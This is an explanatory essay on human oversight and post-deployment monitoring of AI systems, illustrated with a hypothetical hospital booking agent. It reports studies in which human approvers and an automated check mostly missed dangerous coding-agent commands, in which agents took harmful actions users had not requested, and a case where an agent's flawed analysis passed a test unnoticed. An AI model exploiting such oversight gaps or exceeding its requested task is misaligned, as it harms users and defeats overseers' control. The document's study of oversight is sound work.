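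Utah's earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions, counts cases differently. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and reviewers then sample about 10 per cent at random. Counting each class separately is sensible, because good results with blood pressure tablets are weak evidence of how well the system handles antidepressants. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's Medical Licensing Board was not satisfied, and in April 2026 strongly recommended that Utah suspend the pilot.

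### When the requests arrive together

A review rule can send the right cases to people and still fail if too many arrive at once. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went out. Waymo had programmed its driverless taxis there to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote operator to confirm that it can go and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it began deploying its cars.

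Waymo (2026) described the evening in a filing to the state's utilities commission. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these were due to congestion rather than dark traffic lights. After more than 96 per cent of all the stops, the car drove on by itself.

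More details came out at a city hearing in March 2026. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had about 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, and that one emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. City emergency staff called the company's hotline 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

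A backlog of requests can grow quickly. Suppose staff can answer 300 requests an hour and usually get 100. If demand jumps to 1,000, the queue grows by 700 an hour. After an hour, a new request has 700 others ahead of it and waits two hours and 20 minutes. If demand then falls back to 100, staff shorten the queue by only 200 an hour, so they need another three and a half hours to clear it. Twice as many staff could answer 600 requests an hour, but the queue would still grow by 400 an hour while demand stayed at 1,000.

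Reducing the number of requests helps more. If someone could answer 80 per cent of them together by marking the whole district as blacked out, demand would fall to 200 an hour and no queue would form. Speed matters too. If staff brought demand back to normal after ten minutes, the queue would be about 117 requests, which they could clear in 35 minutes.

Waymo has since made both kinds of change. Its filing describes an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark a region as having a blackout so that cars there send requests less often. Both triggers come from outside the car's own model, since no single car could detect that hundreds of others were sending the same request.

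Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the trouble an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as it began. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculates that poor handling of the queue could cause longer delays than a shortage of operators alone would. Some stalled cars were blocking others, so operators might have needed to free particular cars first.

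A California law gave driverless car companies until July 1, 2026 to let emergency crews reach a human operator by telephone within 30 seconds, KQED reports. The 30-second standard doesn't cover requests from the cars themselves. Gridlock involving Waymo's cars then disrupted San Francisco's July 4 celebrations, and the mayor asked for statewide rules on driverless cars during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

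The hospital's clerks could face a similar surge. If a burst pipe closes a clinic, the agent may send them 300 reasonable requests in one morning. One clerk should be able to make a single decision for the whole clinic. If 300 separate decisions remain and the clerks have time for only 60, they should rank the requests by p × c × H ÷ minutes needed and start with those where a minute of review prevents the most harm. This in effect raises the review threshold for the day. The hospital also has to decide what happens to the other 240, because some of them can't safely wait, such as a booking for a patient who is already on her way. Hurried clerks will also catch fewer mistakes, so c will probably fall during a surge, when the hospital most depends on it.

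A hospital can measure its capacity before an emergency. Smart Cities Dive (2025) cites a paper co-written by law professor Matthew Wansley, which recommends that regulators make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies. The hospital could run its own simulation on a quiet morning by sending the clerks 200 test requests within ten minutes and timing how long the last one waits.

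## Making it possible for reviewers to catch errors

The hospital's rule for sending the booking agent's actions to a clerk assumed that she would stop 60 per cent of the wrong ones. People who approve an agent's actions all day may stop far fewer.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on code with an agent that asked for permission to act. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. Anthropic's automated check on agents' actions blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

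| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A second safeguard adds little if it tends to miss the same things as the first. The testers caught 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it missed. They therefore caught only 6 commands beyond the 937 that the check blocked. Together, the two would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent.

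Testers also became worse at refusing dangerous commands over a session. They refused about 17 per cent of those that came early, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. If the hospital's clerk caught 13.6 per cent of mistakes, a $2 review of a booking that could do $500 of harm would be worthwhile only if more than 2.9 per cent of bookings were wrong. If she caught 5 per cent, the threshold would be 8 per cent.

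Developers might do better on their own projects. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had none of their own code at risk and knew less about what a command might destroy. But the commands were plainly dangerous, and people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic, which sells the product, also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of sessions with the automated check. The users and their work may have differed between the two groups, which could explain part of the gap.

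### When a person improves on the system

A reviewer can make results worse by overruling correct outputs. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23.

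The result depended heavily on which was better alone. When people were, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One group of researchers used the same experimental design for several tasks, including these two:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

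Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI's answer.

There is also an arithmetical reason. Suppose a system is right in a share a of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share c of its mistakes but spoils a share f of its correct outputs. She raises the number of correct results only if

(1 − a) × c > a × f.

Suppose the clerk corrects 60 per cent of wrong bookings and spoils 5 per cent of right ones. If the agent gets 800 of 1,000 bookings right, she corrects 120 and spoils 40. If it gets 950 right, she corrects 30 and spoils about 48. She may still be worth employing if the mistakes she corrects do more harm than the ones she introduces. But as the agent improves, she has to become more selective about which bookings she changes.

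Reviewers can't easily be that selective if they have only the information the system already has. Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate, had more information than the tool they used. Since August 2016, this tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records. A technical fault caused it to miscalculate some of its inputs, often by counting past events as zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen.

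When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers ordered an investigation in almost 60 per cent of the cases where the score was too low and about 30 per cent of the others. Their suspicions were often justified, since the county offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families in that range.

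Workers also overrode scores that were too high, although they needed a supervisor's approval to do so in the riskiest cases. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57 per cent of those it had marked by mistake. When scores were too high but still below the level for mandatory investigation, workers showed little sign of recognising the error.

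De-Arteaga and colleagues credit several features of the job. The workers heard the caller's account and could look up the original records, which still held the correct history. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and they were free to disagree with it. The study examined past decisions, so it can't separate the effects of these features. It also doesn't show that the workers would have done better than a tool without the fault.

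A clerk who can call the patient is in a similar position to those workers. A clerk who sees only "Move visit to 8.30?" and two buttons has less information than the agent. But having the information isn't enough, since most of the testers approved a dangerous command that they could see.

### Automation bias in recent trials

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead to errors of omission, when a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, when a person acts on a wrong recommendation. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a system after seeing it make mistakes, even when it could help them.

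Doctors can fail to benefit from a good AI system. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and doctors with only conventional resources scored 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The models have improved since, but *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues. AI advice improved diagnosis as either a first or a second opinion, but doctors with AI did not clearly beat AI alone.

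Bad advice from AI can mislead even doctors trained in its use. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70 per cent did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice for one group, and that group scored significantly lower than the other. The other group's error-free advice may have helped it, which could explain part of the gap, and the trial does not show how either group would have done without advice.

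In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians questions about skin disease. Each physician answered alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources, judged whether any source supported that answer, and could change their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

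The most informative cases are those where either the physician or the assistant was right at first, but not both:

| | Physician wrong, assistant right: physician switched | Physician right, assistant wrong: physician held firm |
|---|---|---|
| A source seemed to support the assistant | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No source seemed to | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians were more willing to accept both good and bad advice when a source seemed to support it. Relying on this was reasonable, since the assistant was right in 121 of the 144 cases with apparent support. Across all 219 cases, the physicians finished with the right answer in 141. If they had always followed the assistant, they would have been right in 171, but they would also have accepted all 48 mistakes they were in a position to stop. Some of these groups are small, and because the researchers didn't assign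 sources at random, differences between the questions may explain part of the pattern.

Other studies report much less harm, but their figures depend on what they count. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI. Their diagnoses were less accurate with AI in only 0.6 per cent of 5,264 observations, but the model was wrong in just 120 of these. The pathologists agreed with 93 of its wrong predictions, though in 81 of those observations the diagnosis had also been wrong without AI. The model's errors could therefore have misled a pathologist who was otherwise right in at most 39 observations, and they did so in 12, or at least 31 per cent. The comparable figure for Chanda and colleagues' physicians is 35 per cent. The overall rate was low more because the model was rarely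 wrong than because the pathologists caught its errors.

### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if she meets four conditions. The hospital's clerk could fail any of them:

| Condition | What it requires | How the clerk could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic access | She knows enough to recognise a risk and what would reduce it | Her screen shows the new time, but not how the patient will get there |
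| Causal power | She can change what happens | The patient already has the agent's message when the clerk rejects it |
| Self-control | She can keep her attention on the task and act on her decisions | She is on her two-hundredth request of the day |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | Her manager judges her by how fast she clears the queue |

All four conditions are necessary, so a better screen won't help a clerk whose rejections arrive too late. Some measures help with one condition but hurt another. For example, making the clerk accountable may encourage her to look more carefully. But Sterz and colleagues warn that if she has to write a report each time she overrules the agent, she may let a doubtful booking through because she can't justify her objection.

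A lack of power may also affect how people see their role. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of AI support for people overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than those with a choice. The hospital should not expect a clerk to take much interest in bookings she can't change.

In their laboratory study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh divide oversight into four components. Users need knowledge of what the system can do and how it fails, observation of what it is doing, control over what it may do, and timely intervention when something goes wrong. Intervention depends on the other three, but builders give it the most attention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of an agent's work.

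One of their cases shows why observation matters. Scientists asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used one fly's data to represent them all. That fly moved at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the accepted range and passed the test. The scientists discovered the mistake only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

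Reviewers cannot check everything, because the records are too long. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They recommend showing users the few signs that would reveal a problem. In another task, a researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs over time. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so two lines that rise and fall together mean something is wrong with the data. He could see this at a glance, but the plot would still look normal if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame.

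The hospital could show the clerk each day's visits in one column and the rides booked for them in another. A lapsed ride would leave a gap beside the visit, and she could spot it without reading the agent's log.

### Choosing what to show, and when

Reviewers seem to engage more with plans than with single steps. Claude Code's users reject only 3 per cent of requests to approve an action, but 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Users who reject plans this often are evidently reading them. However, these rates don't measure how often users catch errors, since most single actions are probably harmless and a user may reject a sound plan in favour of another approach.

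For the booking agent, a plan might read "Move nine of Thursday's follow-ups to next month, keep the three wound checks, and message the nine patients." A clerk could see from this that one of the nine needs his stitches out. She would struggle to notice that if the agent sent her a series of separate requests, each of which looked reasonable. But the agent may not follow the plan she approved, so the hospital can have a program compare each action with the plan and send her only the actions that differ.

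The screen should also show what the agent did not see. It could list facts that matter to this booking but that the agent could not check, such as whether somebody travels with the patient. The hospital can draw on the facts that its nurse used to choose patients but that the database had no field for. The best support for this idea comes from Allegheny County, where workers had information from outside the score, but De-Arteaga and colleagues did not test a list of missing facts. The clerk would probably stop reading the list if the same ten items appeared on every request, so it should be short. She also needs time to find out the answers.

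Reviewers can also judge the case themselves before they see the system's output, which can otherwise anchor their judgement. Someone who has just seen a high risk score, for instance, tends to notice the facts that fit it. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case first partly counters this effect, though people then accept the system less readily.

The evidence is mixed on how much judging first helps. Chanda and colleagues' physicians all answered first, but they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the assistant was wrong. People can also become too attached to their first answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their initial assessment, whether or not the suggestions were right. The study found automation bias in its purest form in about 7 per cent of cases. Judging first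 also means doing the whole task, so the hospital would have time for it only on a sample of bookings or on those with the highest stakes.

Explanations have a poor record of helping reviewers catch AI errors, and they can make wrong recommendations more convincing as well as right ones. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

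Sources are more useful, because a reviewer can check them. On 192 of Chanda and colleagues' questions, the assistant was right 92.9 per cent of the time when most raters thought a source supported its answer, and 65.8 per cent when they did not. But a source can be genuine and still not apply to the case. If the agent writes that Mr Grant prefers mornings, the clerk should see the entry this came from and its date. If the entry is from before he started dialysis, the clerk has a reason to call him.

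The hospital can also use AI to help the reviewer. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which a system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system goes ahead. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, people chose more accurately when the method limited their options. The booking agent could offer the clerk three appointments, and she would have to compare them to choose one. But the probability holds only while new cases resemble past ones. If the early bus no longer runs, all three appointments might be impossible for the patient.

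The automated check and the testers tended to miss the same commands, so an organisation should not assume that AI and human reviewers will catch each other's misses. The hospital would gain more by giving the program and the clerk different tasks. The program can compare every booking with the diary and the transport list, and the clerk can look for information that is in neither.

### Giving reviewers a job they can do

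People who know how to do a task tend to keep doing it themselves when their job is to oversee it. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 12 people who had graded students' work in computer science or psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's. They found this inefficient, and many felt frustrated, bored or useless.

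Afterwards, the participants said they would need a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its grades, a meaningful contribution to make, and contact with other people or with the AI itself. Then they designed screens on paper. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each grade because it would lead reviewers to grade everything again. All the groups wanted ways to sort or group the answers, for example to start with those where the AI was least confident. Some added reminders to take a break or to finish after a set time. One participant found the work more satisfying when he looked for students whom the AI might have failed unfairly.

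Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with research on job design into 12 considerations for people who design such screens. The workshops show what reviewers wanted, but nobody measured whether the designs would help them catch more errors. Sorting by confidence could even cause reviewers to miss more errors, by steering them away from mistakes the AI made with high confidence.

A second study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), followed eight tutors at work on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and each tutor reviewed at least five of its conversations a week and commented on its behaviour. The workload was manageable and the tutors had plenty of freedom, but they found the task repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. One called the task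 "time-consuming for the wrong reasons."

After about two months, the researchers changed the screen so that tutors could filter conversations, share interesting ones with each other, save some for later, message students, and receive feedback on their own comments. The researchers also used the tutors' comments once to change how the assistant behaved. Tutors liked the filter and the sharing best. In the questionnaires, all but one felt more competent at the task than before, but this is weak evidence, since it comes from eight people and about three weeks of use.

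Two problems remained that no screen could solve. First, the tutors had no agreed standard for how the assistant should behave, and someone responsible for the course had to set one. One tutor realised that he had treated something as a problem in one conversation and "as the opposite" in another. Second, the tutors rarely saw their comments lead to changes, because the lecturer wanted to check how good the comments were before letting them affect students.

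Both problems could easily arise at the hospital. If one clerk rejects any change with less than a week's notice and another accepts two days, the agent's developers can learn very little from their decisions. The hospital should set the rule itself and tell the clerks each month what changed because of their rejections. To keep the work interesting, it could let them choose some of the cases they review, but it should assign the rest at random because the most interesting bookings aren't necessarily the ones most likely to be wrong.

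It is harder to judge whether breaks and rotation help. The testers' catch rate may have fallen from 17 to 5 per cent because they were tired, which a rest might cure. It may also have fallen because every earlier request had been harmless, which taught them that approving was safe. Sterz and colleagues call this learned carelessness, a term from earlier research on automation. If that was the cause, a clerk might return from a break just as ready to approve. Training that exposes people to the system's mistakes could help more, because it gives them experience of finding some.

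Rotation also can't raise the catch rate above that of a fresh reviewer, which was only 17 per cent in this experiment. The hospital should therefore first reduce the number of requests by letting the agent make harmless changes without asking, then divide the rest among the clerks. It should also avoid rushing them. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it seemed to make the pathologists' errors follow the AI's wrong answers more closely. The study had few cases of automation bias, so it could have missed an effect on frequency.

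### Loss of skill

The call workers in Allegheny County had made decisions without a score before they started using one. A clerk hired after the agent is in use won't have that experience, and a clerk who used to book visits herself may lose the skill.

The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for growths called adenomas that can become cancerous. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI that highlights possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. But a 2025 study found that after doctors began using AI routinely, the detection rate in examinations without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

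Sánchez treats this result as a signal that needs further testing, because the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. The patients, the workload or the choice of which examinations to do without AI could have changed between the periods. Even if AI caused the whole drop, the study does not show how long it would last or whether practice would reverse it. A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to work regularly without AI and compare everyone's unassisted results a year later.

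It also matters how often doctors will have to work unaided. If the AI is always on and finds more growths than doctors lose the ability to find, patients may still benefit overall. The loss is more serious for a reviewer, whose job is to notice when the system is wrong, because she needs her own skill in the cases where the system's output can't guide her.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion essay, argues that oversight weakens as systems improve, because people hand over more of the work that kept them competent. It recommends that organisations require regular practice without AI, just as pilots must practise flying without the autopilot. The comparison is reasonable, but the essay offers no evidence of how much practice a reviewer needs. Learning from the system does not fully replace this practice. Faas and colleagues warn that tutors who learn from the assistant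 they oversee may come to judge it by its own standards.

The hospital can use its existing checks to give clerks some practice. When a clerk calls a patient from the random sample of 400 bookings a year, she could choose an appointment with the patient before she sees the agent's choice. Each of the four clerks would do this about twice a week, which is probably too little to teach a new clerk the job. New clerks could spend their first month making bookings without the agent, alongside someone who did the work before the agent was introduced.

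## Watching for harm after deployment

A clerk who approves a booking rarely learns whether the patient arrived. The evidence may appear weeks later in the transport office's records or on another hospital's ward, so someone has to collect it and compare it with what the system did.

Few makers of medical AI plan to monitor their tools after deployment. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review which found that only 9 per cent of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for post-deployment surveillance. *From Algorithm to Bedside* states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, though it gives no count. A hospital can monitor a tool even if its maker has no plan to, and neither source shows how much monitoring hospitals do themselves.

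Hospitals have many uses of AI to monitor. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 59 per cent of US hospitals used AI in 2025 to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up, and 53 per cent used it to help with scheduling. Hospitals also lack agreed methods for monitoring. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on workshops with about 200 outside experts, who described a lack of trusted standards and uncertainty about what to measure.

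### What to record

The hospital should keep enough information to reconstruct any booking its agent made: the patient's record as the agent read it, the version of the model and its instructions, every action, and every reply from the diary. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains why a description of the harm isn't enough. It cites two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle and similar harm, one linked to unexpected braking and the other to a misidentified stop sign. An engineer who knew only about the harm might make the same repair for both.

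When the clerk changes a booking, the hospital should log the agent's version, her version and her reason. If the diary keeps only the final booking, her corrections hide the agent's mistakes, and the hospital may not find out how many there were until she is away and nobody is correcting them. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* also recommends tracking how long users take to respond. A falling override rate could mean that the agent has improved, but if the clerk's average decision time has dropped from 20 seconds to three, she may have stopped reading the agent's bookings.

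Outcomes and complaints, including complaints that reach the transport office, need the same appointment number as the agent's log. Rao and colleagues describe how hard it is to combine logs from several systems. Other organisations hold the records of some outcomes, such as deaths at home and admissions to other hospitals. Permission to use those records can take months, so the hospital should request it before launch. The hospital also has to limit who can read the combined log, because it will contain a great deal about each patient.

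### What each method can detect

No single method covers all the ways the booking agent could fail:

| Method | A failure it can reveal | A failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms for changed inputs | A software update blanks the field for "lives alone" | The early bus stops running, and no input changes |
| Tracking outcomes | More patients miss their visits | A harm that nobody measures, or one too rare to count |
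| A random group handled without the agent | The agent causes missed visits for a reason nobody has thought of | A harm that affects both groups |
| Audits of the agent's logs | The agent moves visits when a nurse asked only for a list | The transport office cancels a ride |
| Reports from staff and patients | A patient waits for a ride that never comes | A patient doesn't know that she should have had an earlier visit |

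Alarms for changed inputs are meant to detect drift, a distribution shift that develops over time. They are fast because the analyst can compare this week's records with last year's without waiting for patient outcomes. But a change in the inputs may be harmless. For example, more older patients come in every winter, and the agent may still book their visits correctly.

Outcome tracking is slower, and a gradual rise is easy to overlook. Suppose the hospital normally gets 10 complaints a month about missed rides, and over six months it gets 13, 14, 12, 15, 13 and 14. No single month is surprising. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the monthly excess, giving running totals of 3, 7, 9, 14, 17 and 21. Chance alone would produce an excess that large in fewer than 1 per cent of half-years. The chart triggers an alarm when the total crosses a limit, which the analyst sets high enough to keep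 false alarms rare.

Randomly assigning some patients to clerks shows what would have happened without the agent over the same months, with the same weather and bus service. But the groups can still affect each other. If the agent takes the best appointment slots within seconds, the clerks' patients get worse ones, and the agent will look better than it is.

Random checks matter most where people no longer review the ordinary cases. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers AI that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals usually find errors by auditing discrepancies between readings, which they can't do when only the AI reads the image. The article suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the AI called normal. It argues that reports of harm probably wouldn't be enough, because people report few problems with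 medical devices.

### When an intervention hides a failure

The nurses' calls can conceal a fault in the list that directs them. Suppose that 1,500 of the hospital's 10,000 patients would return if nobody called them, and that a call halves a patient's risk. Then an update scrambles the scores, and the list becomes no better than a random choice:

| | The list works | The list is random |
|---|---|---|
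| Called patients who would have returned without a call | 600 of 2,000 (30%) | 300 of 2,000 (15%) |
| Called patients who return | 300 of 2,000 (15%) | 150 of 2,000 (7.5%) |
| Other patients who return | 900 of 8,000 (11%) | 1,200 of 8,000 (15%) |
| All patients who return | 1,200 | 1,350 |

A manager who compares the two groups will think the calls have become much more effective, because called patients now return half as often as the others. In fact, 150 more people are coming back in total, but he could blame that increase on a hard winter.

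The top row would reveal the fault, but nobody can observe it while the nurses call everyone on the list. If the hospital skips calls to 200 randomly chosen patients on the list, about 60 of them will be readmitted if the list works and about 30 if it doesn't. With a working list, calls would have prevented about 30 of those 60 readmissions. Giving the 200 calls to lower-ranked patients by lottery would prevent about 11, so the test would lead to about 19 more readmissions overall. Skipping only patients near the cut-off would do less harm because they benefit less from calls, but it wouldn't show whether the top of the list is still right.

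Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, studied this problem with a simulated readmission model. A doctor who sees a high score may book a follow-up visit within five days. As with the blood-pressure model, successful treatment makes the warnings look wrong more often than they are. The model's low-risk predictions also look right more often than they are, because patients who don't get a visit are mostly at low risk. The score can also influence the outcome directly, if emergency doctors are more willing to readmit someone with a high score.

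The researchers made patients' risk jump partway through each simulation and measured how soon different methods detected the change. A method that ignored the effect of the visits was the fastest when risk changed for everyone, partly because the model's warnings had already begun to look less accurate at launch, but it was one of the slowest in some other tests. The most reliable method checked for overconfident predictions in several groups of patients.

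Assigning visits at random sped up alarms when risk rose among patients with a visit, but slowed them when risk rose among patients without one, because it left fewer patients without a visit. Feng and colleagues consider it reasonable to monitor this model without random assignment, as long as the records include everything that influenced both the doctor's decision and the outcome. Our hospital can't assume that, because its nurses choose 200 patients themselves, often for reasons the database doesn't contain.

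*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) uses simulations to examine how over-trust in a model can delay the discovery that it has deteriorated. If doctors treat every patient the model flags, there are no untreated patients with high scores whose outcomes could reveal its errors.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose that 1.0 per cent of the clerks' bookings lead to some harm, and the hospital wants to know if the agent has raised this to 1.5 per cent. The number of bookings it needs in each group is roughly

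n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent when the rates are really equal. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, which means it will detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. Here the square bracket is 0.0247 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so n is about 7,700.

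The hospital makes 20,000 bookings a year. If it splits them evenly between the agent and the clerks, the comparison takes this long:

| Rise in the rate of harm | Bookings needed in each group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% to 2.0% | 2,300 | 3 months |
| 1.0% to 1.5% | 7,700 | 9 months |
| 0.10% to 0.15% | 78,000 | 8 years |
| 0.010% to 0.015% | 780,000 | 78 years |

In the nine-month comparison, the agent would harm nearly 40 more patients than the clerks before the hospital knew the result. An even split also means that clerks must still handle half of the bookings. If they handled only one in ten, the same comparison would need about 3,600 bookings by clerks and 32,600 by the agent, which would take nearly two years.

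For rare harms, then, the hospital can't wait for a significant rise. If a patient dies after a missed visit, staff should trace that booking through the logs and search for others like it. They can also track a more common event that precedes the harm. For example, if one lapsed ride in 100 ends in an emergency, the hospital can count lapsed rides and act on them. Hospitals that use the same agent could also pool their cases, as long as they define harm the same way.

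### Measuring something other than the objective

A large sample does not help with an outcome that nobody measures. In 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked posts by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying or by lingering for two minutes. The company's experiments showed that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with posts in chronological order, so the ranking was a success by that measure.

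In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked users about other effects. For each of 806 people, they collected the first ten posts the ranking would have shown and the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all the posts in random order.

The ranked posts expressed more anger than the newest posts, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about their opponents, by 0.17. Participants liked the ranked posts slightly better overall (0.06), but they wanted the ranked political posts less than the newest political posts (−0.18). The comparison with the newest posts shows that the anger wasn't just a result of whom people had chosen to follow.

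The study covered a single point in time and doesn't show that the ranking changed anyone's politics. Milli and colleagues cite experiments of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect on polarisation. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 US users with the values those users said they held, and again found a mismatch.

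One possible fix is to rank posts by what users say they want. When Milli and colleagues simulated this with the posts they had collected, anger fell, but the posts that disappeared were mainly from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's political opponents stayed about the same. A system therefore still needs monitoring after its objective has been corrected.

The hospital could look for effects like these by calling 50 randomly chosen patients a month and asking how their last appointment went. If a problem affects one patient in 20, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one of the 50 has had it. Because the question is open, patients may mention problems that no one thought to include on a form, such as having to pay for a taxi.

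### What usage figures say about supervision

Companies can also monitor the people who supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, examined how people used Claude Code. New users let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

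Anthropic suggests that experienced users shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, since someone who approves every action has less reason to interrupt. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasised that experienced users give AI more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

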